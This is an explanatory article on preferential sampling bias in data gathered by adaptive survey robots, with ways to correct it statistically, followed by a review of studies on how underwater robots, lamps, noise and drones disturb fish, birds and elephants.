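Sampling is preferential when the sampling locations and the field under study are statistically dependent. That definition comes from Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010), in *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling*. In their model, the expected number of samples per unit area at a place x is

λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x))

where S(x) is the value of the hidden field there, α sets the overall amount of sampling and β sets the strength of the preference. If β is 0, the field has no influence on the locations. If β is positive, the samples crowd into places where the field is high.

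Clustered sampling makes predictions less precise, but it biases them only if it is preferential, meaning that the clusters follow the field. In 500 simulated surveys of 100 samples each, Diggle and colleagues placed the samples in three different ways on a field with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. They then used a standard method to predict the value at a point near the middle of the area. With random locations, the prediction was right on average. With preferential locations (β = 2), it was about 1 too high on average. With locations that were just as clustered but unrelated to the field, it was again right on average, though its typical error was about twice as large as with random locations.

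It can be hard to guess whether a survey favoured places with high or low values. Diggle and colleagues reanalysed two surveys of lead in moss in Galicia, Spain. The 1997 survey had 63 unevenly spaced sites with a mean of 4.7 micrograms per gram, and the 2000 survey had 132 sites on a near-regular grid with a mean of 2.2. The fitted β was negative, meaning that the 1997 survey favoured less polluted places, although its higher mean might suggest the opposite. Most of its sites were in the north, where lead levels were lower than in the south. Allowing for this preference raised the highest predicted level in 1997 from 6.0 to 7.7. The negative β depends on letting the average level differ between the two years, and assuming a constant average would have made it positive.

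### Comparisons can survive when averages do not

Preferential sampling harms some results more than others. In *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied regressions that model the value at each place as an intercept, plus known covariates such as depth multiplied by coefficients, plus a random field. They proved that, under certain conditions and over a large enough area, ordinary least squares correctly estimates every coefficient except the intercept, which is off by the covariance between the random field and the log of the sampling intensity at the same place.

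Suppose the field is the log of fish density, measured from its average, with a variance of 0.5. Suppose also that the log of the sampling intensity equals the field plus a constant, which means that a place with twice the fish gets twice the samples. The covariance is then 0.5. Before sampling, the field's values follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−y²). Sampling multiplies that by exp(y), and

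exp(−y²) × exp(y) = exp(0.25) × exp(−(y − 0.5)²)

This is the same bell curve moved up by 0.5, so on the original scale the typical density is overstated by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The curve moves by the same amount at every depth, so the estimated effect of depth doesn't change. A biologist could therefore trust the robot's data to show how fish density changes with depth, but not how many fish there are.

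The error cancels out of comparisons only if the robot's preference is equally strong everywhere. If the robot seeks out fish over coral but crosses sand in straight lines, the estimated log density is 0.5 too high on coral and correct on sand, so the difference between them is also 0.5 too high. Lu and colleagues also assume that the field and the log of the intensity are jointly Gaussian, and that sample locations are independent of each other once the intensity is fixed. Their theorem is encouraging for comparisons between habitats or depths, but it does not cover a robot's track, because each stop is near the last one and the locations are therefore not independent.

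The intercept is harder to correct than the theorem might suggest. Lu and colleagues estimate the covariance from the data, essentially by checking whether readings are higher where samples are crowded. In one set of simulations with a true intercept of 1, the standard maximum-likelihood method gave 1.39 on average, and the correction reduced this to 1.06. When the link between the field and the sampling was more complicated, the correction only reduced the average from 1.39 to 1.21. A moving robot's samples are crowded along its track whether or not it prefers high values, so crowding is weaker evidence of such a preference.

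### When an analyst can ignore the robot's choices

Data can mislead when the choice of where to sample depends on values that were not recorded, as can happen when animals carry the sensors. Dinsdale and Salibian-Barrera (2019), in *Modelling ocean temperatures from bio-probes under preferential sampling*, analysed 1,630 sea temperatures recorded by tags on elephant seals in the southern Indian Ocean. The seals tend to follow prey into cooler water and can feel the water between recordings, so their routes depend on temperatures the tags did not record.

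A robot's software has no such private knowledge. If it chooses each destination from the recorded readings alone, the choice reveals nothing about the field that the readings don't already show. Chipeta and Diggle (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, give the proof. Let S be the whole hidden field, x₁ and x₂ the first two sampling locations, and y₁ and y₂ the readings there. For a given field, the probability of the complete record is

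p(x₁) × p(y₁ | x₁, S) × p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, S)

if the sensor's errors are independent. The two terms for the choice of location, p(x₁) and p(x₂ | x₁, y₁), do not contain S. To judge which of two possible fields fits the data better, an analyst divides one probability by the other, and those terms cancel. What is left is the formula for a fixed survey that happened to visit the same places. The argument extends to any number of moves. Chipeta and Diggle relate it to a 1976 result by Rubin on missing data, that an analyst can ignore why values are missing if the reason depends only on the values that are present.

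By the 2010 definition, a robot that heads for high readings is still sampling preferentially, because its sampling locations and the field are statistically dependent. But its choices depend on the field only through data that the analyst has, so a correct model already accounts for the dependence.

The raw average of data the robot chose to collect is not a reliable estimate of the true average. Suppose half of the places on a reef are rich, with a fish in 75% of camera frames, and half are poor, with a fish in 25%. The true average over the reef is 50%. The robot takes one frame at each place, and a second only if the first contains a fish.

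| Frames at a place | Share of places | Chance that the place is rich | Model's estimate of the fish rate | Raw fish rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fish | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Fish, then no fish | 18.75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fish twice | 31.25% | 90% | 70% | 100% |

Each place's chance of being rich comes from applying Bayes' rule to the frames, and it is exactly right even though the calculation has no term for the robot's decision to stay or leave. For example, a quarter of the places the robot leaves after one empty frame are rich, as calculated. Averaged over all places, the model's estimate is 50%, the true rate.

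Pooling all the frames gives a rate of 54%, which overstates how common fish are on the reef because the robot takes more frames at rich places. Averaging the raw rates from each place gives 41%, which is too low. These rates tend to be too low because an unlucky empty frame ends the visit, while a lucky frame with a fish is followed by a second that may offset it. The same bias occurs with bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and favour those that have done well so far. According to *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026), the average recorded for each option is systematically too low.

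A Gaussian process map corresponds to the column of model estimates. To estimate the reef's mean density, an analyst should average the map's predictions over every cell, including those the robot never visited, instead of averaging the readings.

Adaptive choice can also make the map more precise. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues, 2015) simulated surveys of 100 out of 4,096 possible locations, as preparation for mapping malaria in Malawi. The average variance of the predictions was 0.33 when all 100 locations were chosen in advance, and 0.24 when 30 were chosen in advance and the other 70 were added one at a time where the map was least certain. This was a favourable test, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the analysis used.

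### Where the argument breaks down

The proof requires the record to include everything that influenced the route. On Lake Erie, people decided some of the vehicle's moves over Slack. If they relied only on the vehicle's data and satellite images, the proof still holds once an analyst adds the images to the model. It fails if someone on a boat sees a school of fish and steers the robot there without recording why. If such an operator sends the camera robot to rich places three times as often as to poor ones, half of the places it leaves after an empty frame are rich, but a model that omits the operator's influence still gives each of those places a one-in-four chance of being rich.

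The starting point matters for the same reason. Chipeta and Diggle require the initial locations to be independent of the field being measured, but biologists often launch a robot at a reef they already know to be rich. If they know this from earlier surveys, those surveys belong in the model. If they know it from a local fisher, the robot's data may support conclusions about that reef but not about reefs in general.

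Unrecorded currents can also affect both where a robot samples and what it measures. Where surface currents converge, they can gather both algae and a drifting robot, so the robot's position provides information about the algae beyond its readings. Recording the robot's actual positions doesn't solve this, but it is still essential. In *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty*, assigning the Barbados AUV's readings to its planned positions would have put some of them in the wrong places.

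**Wrong settings** can make the model's predictions wrong even when the record is complete. In the 100-cell example, if the correlation length is too long, each rich cell might raise the prediction for two poor neighbours from 1 fish to 13. The ten rich cells would then add 240 nonexistent fish to the map, raising its mean from 3.4 to 5.8 fish per cell. A lawnmower survey would measure many of those neighbours and correct the error, but a robot that relies on its map may never visit them.

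*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) examines this problem for adaptive experiments in general. It shows that bias in adaptively chosen data can be expected when the model is wrong, and that models which allow for more noise in the observations are less affected. On a reef, that would mean setting the software to treat the counts as less reliable. A count of 25 would then have less effect on the neighbouring cells, but the map would be smoother and its hotspots less distinct.

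**Undetected animals** bias the estimates because the model treats a count as the number of fish present. If the camera misses the same share of fish everywhere, the estimated total is too low but the spatial pattern is right. Usually the share varies. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the fish in the rich cells, where they hide behind one another and among coral, and 90% in the poor ones. The average counts are then 15 and 0.9 instead of 25 and 1, and even a correctly weighted mean is 2.3 instead of 3.4. Correcting this requires measuring the detection rate in each kind of place, for example by having divers count the same cells. Fish that flee before the camera arrives are harder to correct for, because the robot has changed the number present.

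In **a changing field**, a reading describes only the moment it was taken. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates 200 measurements of two options whose values both rise steadily, one twice as fast as the other. The first 50 choices are random. After that, the algorithm chooses the option with the higher average so far 80% of the time. If the options were two reefs, their true averages over the survey would be 100.5 and 201, but the raw averages would be about 80 and 217, since the poorer reef gets a larger share of its visits early, when values are low. Plain inverse-probability weights, which use the chance of selection at the time of each visit, remove this bias in the simulation, but a map that treats the field as constant does not. Dinsdale and Salibian-Barrera treated sea temperature as constant from July to September, a strong assumption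 over three months. A robot's software can instead model the correlation between two readings as falling with both the time and the distance between them.

### Corrections after the survey

The right correction depends on the target quantity and on what the team recorded during the mission.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | A known chance of selection above zero for every cell | Means and totals |
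| Habitat weighting | The area of each habitat, and no preference within a habitat | Means and totals |
| Joint model of field and sampling | The right formula for how the field influenced the route | Means and maps, even after unrecorded influences |
| Random subsample | Some stops chosen at random | Means and totals, and the average error of a map |
| Log of every decision | Preparation before the mission | Nothing alone, but it supports the other remedies |

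None of them can recover species that the sensor can't detect, so a count of species needs another instrument.

**Inverse-probability weights** have the advantage of requiring no model of the field. But most of the planners described earlier go to the single best-scoring place. Given the readings so far, that place had a selection probability of 1 and every other place had a probability of 0, so there are no useful weights. Vedensky, Parker and Holan (2022), in *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling*, note that spatial data rarely come with selection probabilities. Engineers can provide them by having the software choose each destination at random, with higher probabilities for higher-scoring places, and record those probabilities.

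The recorded probabilities have to be the ones the software actually used when choosing. In *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026), simulated experiments adapted their choices while keeping every probability between 5% and 95%. When the analysis used the true probabilities, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. When it assumed a probability of 50% throughout, the estimates were severely biased and the intervals missed the right answer far too often.

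Correct weights make the estimate right on average over many missions, but the estimate from one mission can still be far off. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) identifies the weights as an extra source of variance. Suppose one of the 100 cells has 25 fish and a 2% chance of being selected. In 98% of missions the robot misses it, and the estimated mean per cell is 0.25 too low. In the other 2%, its count gets a weight of 50, which adds 1,250 fish to the estimated total and makes the mean 12.25 too high.

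The problem gets worse as a robot concentrates on the places it favours and its chance of sampling elsewhere shrinks towards zero. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) presents an estimator for such data that gives later samples less weight during learning, depending on how strongly the algorithm had begun to favour its best options. Reweighting is also risky if conditions are changing. In the simulation with two rising options, an earlier method that adjusts the weights to reduce variance was noticeably biased, but plain weights were not. For a survey in moving water, setting a minimum chance of selection before launch is safer than making a complicated correction afterwards.

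Some adaptive rules make the chances easy to calculate. One is adaptive cluster sampling, which Thompson developed in *Adaptive cluster sampling* (1989). A survey starts with randomly chosen cells. Whenever a cell meets some condition, such as containing more than five fish, the survey adds its neighbours, and it continues until it has covered the whole cluster. Suppose the ten rich cells form one block and the survey starts with ten random cells. The chance of hitting the block is about 67%, so the estimator divides the block's 250 fish by 0.67. The estimated mean is about 4.6 when the survey hits the block and 1.0 when it misses. Over repeated surveys, the estimates average 3.4 without any assumptions about how fish are distributed, although no single survey gives that answer.

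Meeden and Qureshi (2024), in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, note that such an estimator can have a smaller variance than the standard one for rare populations. Rapley and Welsh, in *Model-Based Inferences from Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, also model the clustering and report better population estimates, but their approach is no longer free of assumptions. Adaptive cluster sampling suits a robot that follows a grid and makes extra passes around high readings, like the oil sampler off Santa Barbara. If the robot's grid starts at a random point, a simpler option is to calculate the mean from the grid readings alone and use the extra passes only to describe the hotspots.

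**Habitat weighting**, which survey statisticians call post-stratification, averages the counts within each habitat and weights each average by the habitat's area. If the rich cells are all coral and the poor ones all sand, the mean is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4. A robot that maps the seabed with its cameras can supply the areas. But if it also samples the most crowded coral heads more often, the coral average is still too high. Including habitat in a regression has the same weakness. Vedensky and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which adding such a covariate did little to reduce the bias.

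**Joint models** fit the field and the sampling locations together, so a lack of samples in a place becomes evidence about the field there. Of the remedies listed here, only joint models can correct a map for an unrecorded influence. Dinsdale and Salibian-Barrera built one for moving samplers, in which the direction of a random walk depends on the local temperature gradient. In simulations, it predicted better than standard methods when the walkers had a preference, and about as well when they had none. On the real seal data, it gave noticeably different sea temperatures.

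Other researchers have applied the same idea elsewhere. Gelfand and Shirota (2019), in *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data*, used it to improve predictions of where invasive plants grow in New England. Ferreira and Gamerman (2015), in *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling*, found that applying it changes the best places to take new measurements, which matters to a team planning a second mission.

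The analyst has to guess how the preference works. Zidek points out that committees, guidelines and nearby highways complicate the choice of real monitoring sites, so a simple formula would describe it badly. A robot's written objective is easier to model than a committee, but an operator's hunches are no easier. The data may also contain little information about the preference. When Diggle and colleagues fitted their model to the 1997 lead survey alone, they had trouble estimating the uncertainty in β, and adding the evenly spaced survey from 2000 made the model much easier to estimate. Lu and colleagues found that when the assumed link was wrong, a joint model still estimated the intercept well, at 1.07 against a true 1, but misjudged how quickly the field varied from place to place. The joint model also took 19 minutes, compared with two seconds for their own method. A joint model is unnecessary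 if the robot based every choice of destination on recorded data.

A random subsample guards against neglecting habitats during the mission, and the average of its stops is also an unbiased estimate of the mean. The estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error would be about 2 with 11 random stops in the 100-cell area.

The random stops are much more useful for checking the map. Suppose the map built from the robot's other stops shows the correct 25 fish in each rich cell but 2 instead of 1 in each poor one, so its mean is 4.3. At the random stops, the map is too high by about 0.9 on average. Subtracting that error from the map's mean gives 3.4. The standard error is about 0.09, because the errors vary much less than the fish counts do. The analyst has to keep the random stops out of the map for this to work, and a poor map would reduce the standard error less. But the corrected mean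 is unbiased however bad the map is, provided the random stops could have landed anywhere in the area and the counts are right. This seems the best default of these remedies for a robot that has to estimate a mean.

Not every use of the data needs a correction. If scientists want to locate a peak, the robot can spend most of its time near it without doing harm. But the highest of many noisy readings probably overstates the peak's height, and a few new readings at the same spot would give a fairer estimate. Bias can even be useful when the robot's images are used to train a fish detector. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) presents weights that remove the bias from actively chosen training data, but finds that the bias can help neural networks trained on relatively little data.

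Logging every decision costs almost nothing compared with ship time. For each move, the log should contain the candidate destinations and their scores, the chance of selecting each one, the model settings at that moment, and where the robot actually went. When a person intervenes, the log should also record what they saw that made them do it. An analyst can then add the sighting to the model as data, instead of having to guess at the operator's preferences or leave that part of the route out of the estimate.

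## How pursuit disturbs the animals being studied

Statistical weights and models can correct for where a robot went, but not for how its arrival affected the animals. If most of the fish around a coral head leave as the robot approaches, its camera accurately counts the fish that remain, but there were more before the robot came.

Disturbance is a change in an animal's behaviour or condition that the robot causes. It may harm the animal, for instance by making it lose feeding time or leave its eggs unguarded. It may also make the data wrong, because biologists usually want to know what animals do when no robot is there. Either problem can occur without the other. A bird that stays on its nest with a racing heart may suffer without affecting the nest count. A fish that swims 5 m to one side and goes on feeding is probably unharmed, but the camera misses it. Attraction is also a disturbance,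 since fish that gather around a lamp make a place look more crowded than it was.

### Why pursuit differs from a passing survey

A vehicle on a fixed survey passes most animals only once. A robot that pursues a signal comes close to the animals because its cameras work best at short range. It stays while the readings are useful and may return later. It does this mostly where the animals are densest.

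In the 100-cell area from the previous section, ten cells hold 25 fish each and the other 90 hold one each. A lawnmower survey that spends a minute in each cell exposes 340 fish for a minute each, or 340 fish-minutes. Suppose an adaptive robot instead spends 50 minutes in the rich cells, five in each, and 50 in the poor ones. The total is then 5 × 250 + 50 × 1 = 1,300 fish-minutes. This is nearly four times the lawnmower survey's exposure, the same factor by which the robot's raw average count was too high.

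Fish-minutes are a rough measure, since five minutes near one fish may do more or less harm than one minute near each of five. But there is some evidence that staying longer and seeking out groups both make reactions more likely. *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife*, a 2025 review, lists a study in which bottlenose dolphins were more likely to react the longer a drone hovered, and another in which groups of guanacos, relatives of the llama, were more likely to react than lone animals. The direction of approach also matters, as elephants, zebras and other savanna mammals reacted less to drones that approached horizontally than to ones that came down from above.

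*Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025) repeats earlier advice to fly over colonies in a lawnmower pattern, which birds may be less likely to mistake for an attack. A robot that heads straight for the densest group goes against this advice. CUREE's ten-minute pursuit of a barracuda was close and long, and nobody knows where the fish would have gone without it.

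### Lamps and empty water

Underwater cameras need lamps at night and in deep water. In *Pelagic organisms avoid white, blue, and red artificial light from scientific instruments*, Geoffroy, Langbehn and colleagues (2021) measured how fish and zooplankton in open water respond to such light. In January 2020, during the polar night, they lowered a frame with a sideways-looking sonar and two LED lamps to between 125 and 140 m at three sites off Svalbard. It stayed there for ten minutes at a time, with the lamps off or shining through a coloured filter. The sonar measured how far away the animals kept, defined as the distance at which echoes reached a tenth of their undisturbed strength.

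| Site | Lamps off | White | Blue | Red | Dimmer red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billefjorden | 24 m | 47–48 m | 42–55 m | 47–51 m | not tested |
| Kongsfjorden | 11 m | 76–94 m | 85–92 m | 54–66 m | 37–43 m |
| Offshore | 12 m | 23 m | 32 m | 32 m | 28 m |

Even with its lamps off, the frame kept animals at a distance, probably because of its turbulence and noise. Turning the lamps on made that distance at least about twice as large everywhere. In the 20 m above the lamps, the echoes received by the ship's sounder fell by more than 90% for every colour. A camera with a 5 m range, like CUREE's, would have filmed water that most of the animals had already left.

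Biologists often use red light because they assume that most marine animals barely see it. Earlier studies found that fish living below 200 m ignored red lamps, but no red sunlight reaches those depths. The Svalbard animals were nearer the surface, and the red lamps used there emitted a broad range of wavelengths, so the animals might not have reacted to a narrower, deeper red.

A second experiment, off Newfoundland, shows how a robot that chose its lamp by the number of animals detected could pick the one that disturbs them more. The researchers hung a baited camera at 35 to 50 m, with a white lamp one night and a red one two nights later, while a boat with an echo sounder passed over it. The echoes weakened by 95–99% under the white lamp and by 27–88% under the red one. But the camera recorded 274 animals in 40 minutes with the white lamp and 68 in 37 minutes with the red. Most were comb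 jellies, and neither recording contained a fish. White light reaches further through the water, so it gave the camera a larger view even as it drove more animals away.

The size of the effect will vary between places. Geoffroy and colleagues didn't identify the species that fled, and other species, including herring and krill, swim towards light. They also didn't test the Newfoundland camera with its lamp off. The results apply to dark, open water and are of little use for predicting how a reef robot would affect animals in daylight.

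### Salmon, robots and noise

Fish farms are good places to test reactions to robots because each cage holds a large, known number of fish of one species. *Salmon behavioural response to robots in an aquaculture sea cage* (Kruusmaa, Gkliva and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of a diver and two robots in a Norwegian cage with 188,000 salmon. U-CAT is an experimental robot that weighs 18 kg and swims with four flippers. Argus Mini is a commercial remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which a pilot steers through a cable. It weighs 90 kg and has six thrusters. In each test, a separate camera filmed from below, and the researchers measured the tail beats of 50 fish and their distance from the intruder.

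On average, the salmon kept 0.5 to 0.7 m from U-CAT and 1.09 m from Argus Mini. They beat their tails more slowly near U-CAT than near Argus Mini, but still faster than with no intruder in the cage. The diver disturbed them most. A swimming diver drove the fish away so quickly that the researchers asked the diver to keep still for the test, and even then more fish fled suddenly from the diver than from either robot.

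The results don't support the researchers' expectation that flippers would disturb fish less than thrusters. Salmon stayed further from Argus Mini with its thrusters off than from U-CAT with its flippers moving. Size or shape may explain the difference, but their effects can't be separated with only two robots. Towing U-CAT with its motors off made little difference, so its motor noise probably wasn't important.

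A quiet robot may startle fish at close range. When researchers covered U-CAT in silver tape and towed it, more fish let it come close and then bolted, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it until the last moment. Fish could react the same way to CUREE when it drifts with its thrusters off.

In *Avoidance behaviours of farmed Atlantic salmon*, Zhang, Bloecher and colleagues (2025) tested sound and light separately. They hung a loudspeaker 8 m deep in two cages and played one-minute tones at five frequencies, with ten-minute breaks. A sonar measured how far the fish stayed from the speaker. At 400 Hz, the distance grew by 28% in one cage and 12% in the other. The fish didn't respond measurably to 100, 200, 600 or 1,000 Hz.

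An earlier study found that the motors of a standard ROV emit noise at 400 to 500 Hz, so engineers might disturb salmon less by choosing motors with a different pitch. However, this evidence alone does not justify redesigning a vehicle. The fish in each cage heard each tone only three times, and the result was barely statistically significant. The speaker was also far louder than the normal background noise on a farm. The salmon did not react at 200 Hz, which is odd because they should hear that frequency well.

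In the light trials, the salmon moved towards a lamp at 8 m and away from one at 12 m. Daylight may explain the difference, since fish near the surface may be seeking light while deeper ones avoid it. The 12 m test used only one cage. If the pattern holds, a robot's lamp could inflate a fish count at 8 m and reduce it at 12 m.

The measurements can't show how long the startled fish took to settle after the 400 Hz tone ended. Fish were again at the original distance within a minute, but the school circles the cage, and the researchers think most of the fish near the speaker afterwards were new arrivals.

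### More fish than expected

Milligan, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *High resolution study of the spatial distributions of abyssal fishes*, found more fish with an AUV than other methods had, which suggests that fish do not always flee from underwater vehicles. The AUV, Autosub6000, surveyed the Porcupine Abyssal Plain in the north-east Atlantic, about 4,850 m down. It followed a fixed route about 3 m above the seabed, and each of its two cameras took a photograph every 0.87 seconds. The downward-facing camera gave a density of 723 fish per square kilometre on the plain, compared with 152 from earlier trawls and 188 from baited cameras.

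The second camera pointed forwards at an angle. Over the whole survey, the downward camera gave a density almost twice as high, at 717 against 369. If fish were fleeing as the vehicle approached, the forward camera should have given the higher density, because the downward one photographs only fish that are still there when the vehicle passes over.

These results are evidence against a strong escape response in the vehicle's path, but they don't rule out disturbance. Milligan and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether fish fled before either camera could see them, or whether the vehicle attracted some species. Trawls may also miss fish that dodge the net. Two cameras on the same vehicle gave different results, which suggests that the counting method can affect estimates as much as the fishes' behaviour does.

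### How close a drone can fly

Reactions are much easier to observe in air. In 2021, Velilla and colleagues flew two drone models, weighing 0.6 and 3.8 kg, towards ten bird colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea. The drones flew in a straight line at heights of 5 to 50 m. An average of up to 8.8% of the birds were in the air when there was no obvious threat nearby, so the researchers called a colony disturbed when more than 10% took off. This happened on 111 of 1,492 flights, or 7.4%.

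| Species | Flights that disturbed the colony | Mean distance at take-off | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 16.1% | 68 m | 173 m |
| Sandwich tern | 16.9% | 78 m | 158 m |
| Black-headed gull | 5.6% | 26 m | 126 m |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 12.1% | 25 m | 67 m |
| Great cormorant | 0.5% | 6 m (one event) | 6 m |
| Eurasian spoonbill | 0% | none | none |

The distances are measured from the drone to the nearest edge of the colony. Drone size made no clear difference, but location may have. Common terns took off on 30% of flights at one colony and 6% at another, so a distance measured at one site may be wrong at another, even for the same species.

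Wider evidence suggests that drones disturb nesting birds less when they fly higher. Cantu de Leija, Mirzadi and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of disturbance caused by drones on nesting birds*, combined 17 studies covering 40,135 birds and counted a bird as disturbed if it left its nest. They report a small effect overall and no evidence of disturbance from drones above 50 m. At or below 50 m, the effect was strongest for birds that nest alone.

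A finding of "no evidence of disturbance" can still mean that a sizeable minority of birds left their nests. The analysis uses log-odds, which are negative whenever fewer than half of the birds leave, and it treats clearly negative values as evidence that drones don't disturb them. The overall value of −1.54 means that about 18% of birds left their nests in a typical study, which a biologist worried about unguarded eggs might consider high. For flights at or below 50 m, about a third left, with a confidence interval from 10% to 67%. The result supports flying higher, but it doesn't show that 50 m is safe for every species. Some of the terns in the Wadden Sea took off when the drone was more than 150 m away.

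### Getting used to the robot

Habituation is a decline in an animal's response after repeated harmless exposure. If animals habituated quickly and completely, a robot's return visits would disturb them less than its first. Carey-Douglas, Jasperse-Sjolander and colleagues tested this with elephants in northern Kenya (*Elephant habituation to drones as a behavioural observation tool*, 2025). Elephants were a demanding choice because they fear bees, and a drone's propellers can sound like a swarm.

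The team flew a drone to 14 elephant groups, up to four times each, for 35 trials. It took off at least 500 m away and downwind, then stayed 120 m above the group, usually for six minutes. A crew in a vehicle filmed the elephants before, during and after each visit. A researcher who had not been there later scored silent one-minute clips without knowing which stage each came from. Signs of disturbance ranged from a raised trunk to running and bunching together.

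The elephants showed some sign of disturbance in half of the trials. By the end of the drone's stay, the share of disturbed animals had fallen to about its level before the flight, and repeat trials had significantly fewer reactions than first ones. Some small changes in activity remained even after repeated visits. These results are encouraging for a drone that stays high and keeps its distance, but they don't show that elephants would get used to one that flew lower to follow them.

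An animal can be stressed even when it looks calm. Carey-Douglas and colleagues cite studies in which bears and sub-Antarctic seabirds had raised heart rates near drones but showed little visible reaction. Velilla and colleagues warn that this may also be true of the cormorants and spoonbills they studied.

Reactions can also decline because the most nervous animals have left. The elephant team largely avoided this problem by recognising individuals and making sure each group's matriarch was present in every repeat trial. A reef robot usually can't recognise individual fish, so if fewer flee on its fifth visit, the fish may have got used to it, or only the bolder ones may remain.

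### Responding to a reaction

A drone could adjust its approach when animals react, but in the Wadden Sea trials people did this by following a rule. After a disturbance, the pilot finished the pass and brought the drone back, and the team waited until the colony had been settled for at least ten minutes. They then flew the rest of the series only at greater heights, apart from occasional repeats to check a result. For ordinary surveys, Velilla and colleagues recommend ending the flight once more than 10% of the birds have taken off.

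Software could apply a similar rule by counting the birds in the air and turning the drone away when too large a share of the colony is flying. It would need a figure for how many birds normally fly at that colony, and it would have to recognise them from far enough away. At 5 m per second, a drone that takes four seconds to confirm a reaction travels another 20 m towards the colony.

A robot that learns how close it can get by approaching until animals flee disturbs them each time it learns something. It would be better to start from the greatest distance at which the species is known to react, and let the software increase that distance when animals react but never reduce it. The absence of a visible reaction is a poor reason to come closer, because the evidence on heart rates suggests that animals can be disturbed without showing it.

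Adjusting flights to the animals' reactions also affects the data on disturbance. Because the Wadden Sea team stopped flying low over colonies that had reacted, the most sensitive species had the fewest low flights, and the disturbance rates measured for them are probably too low. Sandwich terns took off every time the drone flew at 20 m, so the team couldn't test lower flights and found no clear effect of height for that species.

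### Disturbance as a penalty or a limit

Engineers can include disturbance in a robot's objective in two main ways. With a penalty, the score for a site is

I − wD

where I is the expected information, D is the expected disturbance and w is the penalty weight. Suppose site 1 offers information of 10 with a disturbance of 4, and site 2 offers 6 with a disturbance of 1. With a weight of 1, the scores are 6 and 5, and the robot goes to site 1. With a weight of 2, they are 2 and 4, and it goes to site 2. The choice changes at a weight of 4/3.

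The alternative is to set a limit on D. If the limit is 3, site 1 is excluded and the robot goes to site 2, no matter how much information it could collect at site 1.

With a penalty, enough information can justify any disturbance. If site 1 offered 20 instead of 10, the robot would go there even with a weight of 2. The weight is also hard to choose because it sets an exchange rate between information and disturbances such as birds leaving their nests, and no biological measurement can supply that rate. A limit avoids the exchange rate, but it treats a disturbance of 2.9 the same as none. Using both makes sense because the limit rules out serious harm and the penalty discourages needless disturbance below the limit.

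If a robot keeps returning to productive sampling sites, the limit has to apply to the total disturbance at each site. For example, if each visit adds 1 unit of disturbance and the limit is 3, four visits to the same site exceed the limit even though no single visit comes near it. How quickly old visits should stop counting depends on how fast the animals recover.

Disturbance can harm the animals, which counts toward D, and introduce error into the data, which reduces I. If the animals' reaction spoils half of the information at site 1, its value falls from 10 to 5. The robot then chooses site 2 even with a penalty weight of zero, so a team that cared only about its data would still have a reason to avoid disturbing animals.

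Both methods rely on a prediction of D, and using the average can bring the robot too close. Sandwich terns took off when the drone was 78 m away on average, but in one case it was 158 m away. A robot that stayed just beyond 78 m would still make the more nervous colonies take off. Velilla and colleagues base their recommended distances on the maximum instead.

### Animals that flee unseen

A robot that measures disturbance with its own camera counts only the reactions it films. Suppose two sites each have 20 fish and an information value of 10. At the first, 15 fish leave before the robot is close enough to film them, and the other five ignore it. At the second, all 20 stay until it arrives, and then four dart away in front of the camera. The robot records a disturbance of 0 at the first site and 4 at the second. If it subtracts disturbance from information value with a penalty weight of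 1, the sites score 10 and 6, so it returns to the first. Had it counted every fish that fled, the scores would have been −5 and 6, and it would have returned to the second.

The penalty therefore steers the robot towards the most easily frightened animals, and learning from more visits strengthens this preference. A limit on disturbance fails in the same way, because a recorded disturbance of 0 never exceeds it. If the robot is also looking for high fish counts, the low count at the first site may eventually send it elsewhere, but its map will show that site as having few fish.

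The better experiments avoided this problem by observing the animals from somewhere other than the robot. Geoffroy and colleagues used an echo sounder on a ship, Kruusmaa and colleagues used a fixed camera in the cage, and the elephant team had a crew on the ground. A survey team could similarly leave cameras or sound recorders at a few sites well before the robot arrives. A long-range sonar on the robot could also measure the empty space around it, as the one in Svalbard did.

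Another way to measure the disturbance is to vary the robot's approach speed at random. If the robot finds 12 fish on average when it approaches slowly and six when it approaches fast, the fast approach is driving away at least half of the fish that were there. This method needs no extra equipment, but it can't detect fish that flee at both speeds.

### When the robot takes something away

Physical removal is harder to handle because the harm doesn't depend on the animal's reaction. When a robot fills a one-litre bottle, the current soon replaces the plankton it removes. Breaking off a piece of coral does damage that may last for years, but a penalty based on the animal's behaviour would be zero because coral can't flee or show alarm.

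Engineers have designed seabed robots to avoid visible life while collecting nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on parts of the deep-ocean floor. These robots are built for industrial collection rather than surveys, but they also have to choose targets while limiting harm. Avoiding visible animals is better than scraping up everything in the robot's path, and it could spare large animals such as sponges and sea cucumbers if the recognition software works well.

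A nodule collector can't spare animals that are too small to see or that live in the mud. It also removes habitat, because nodules give animals a hard surface to attach to on an otherwise soft seabed. Nodules grow only millimetres in a million years, so an animal that needs one in the future won't find a replacement. The collector may also stir up sediment that settles on animals elsewhere.

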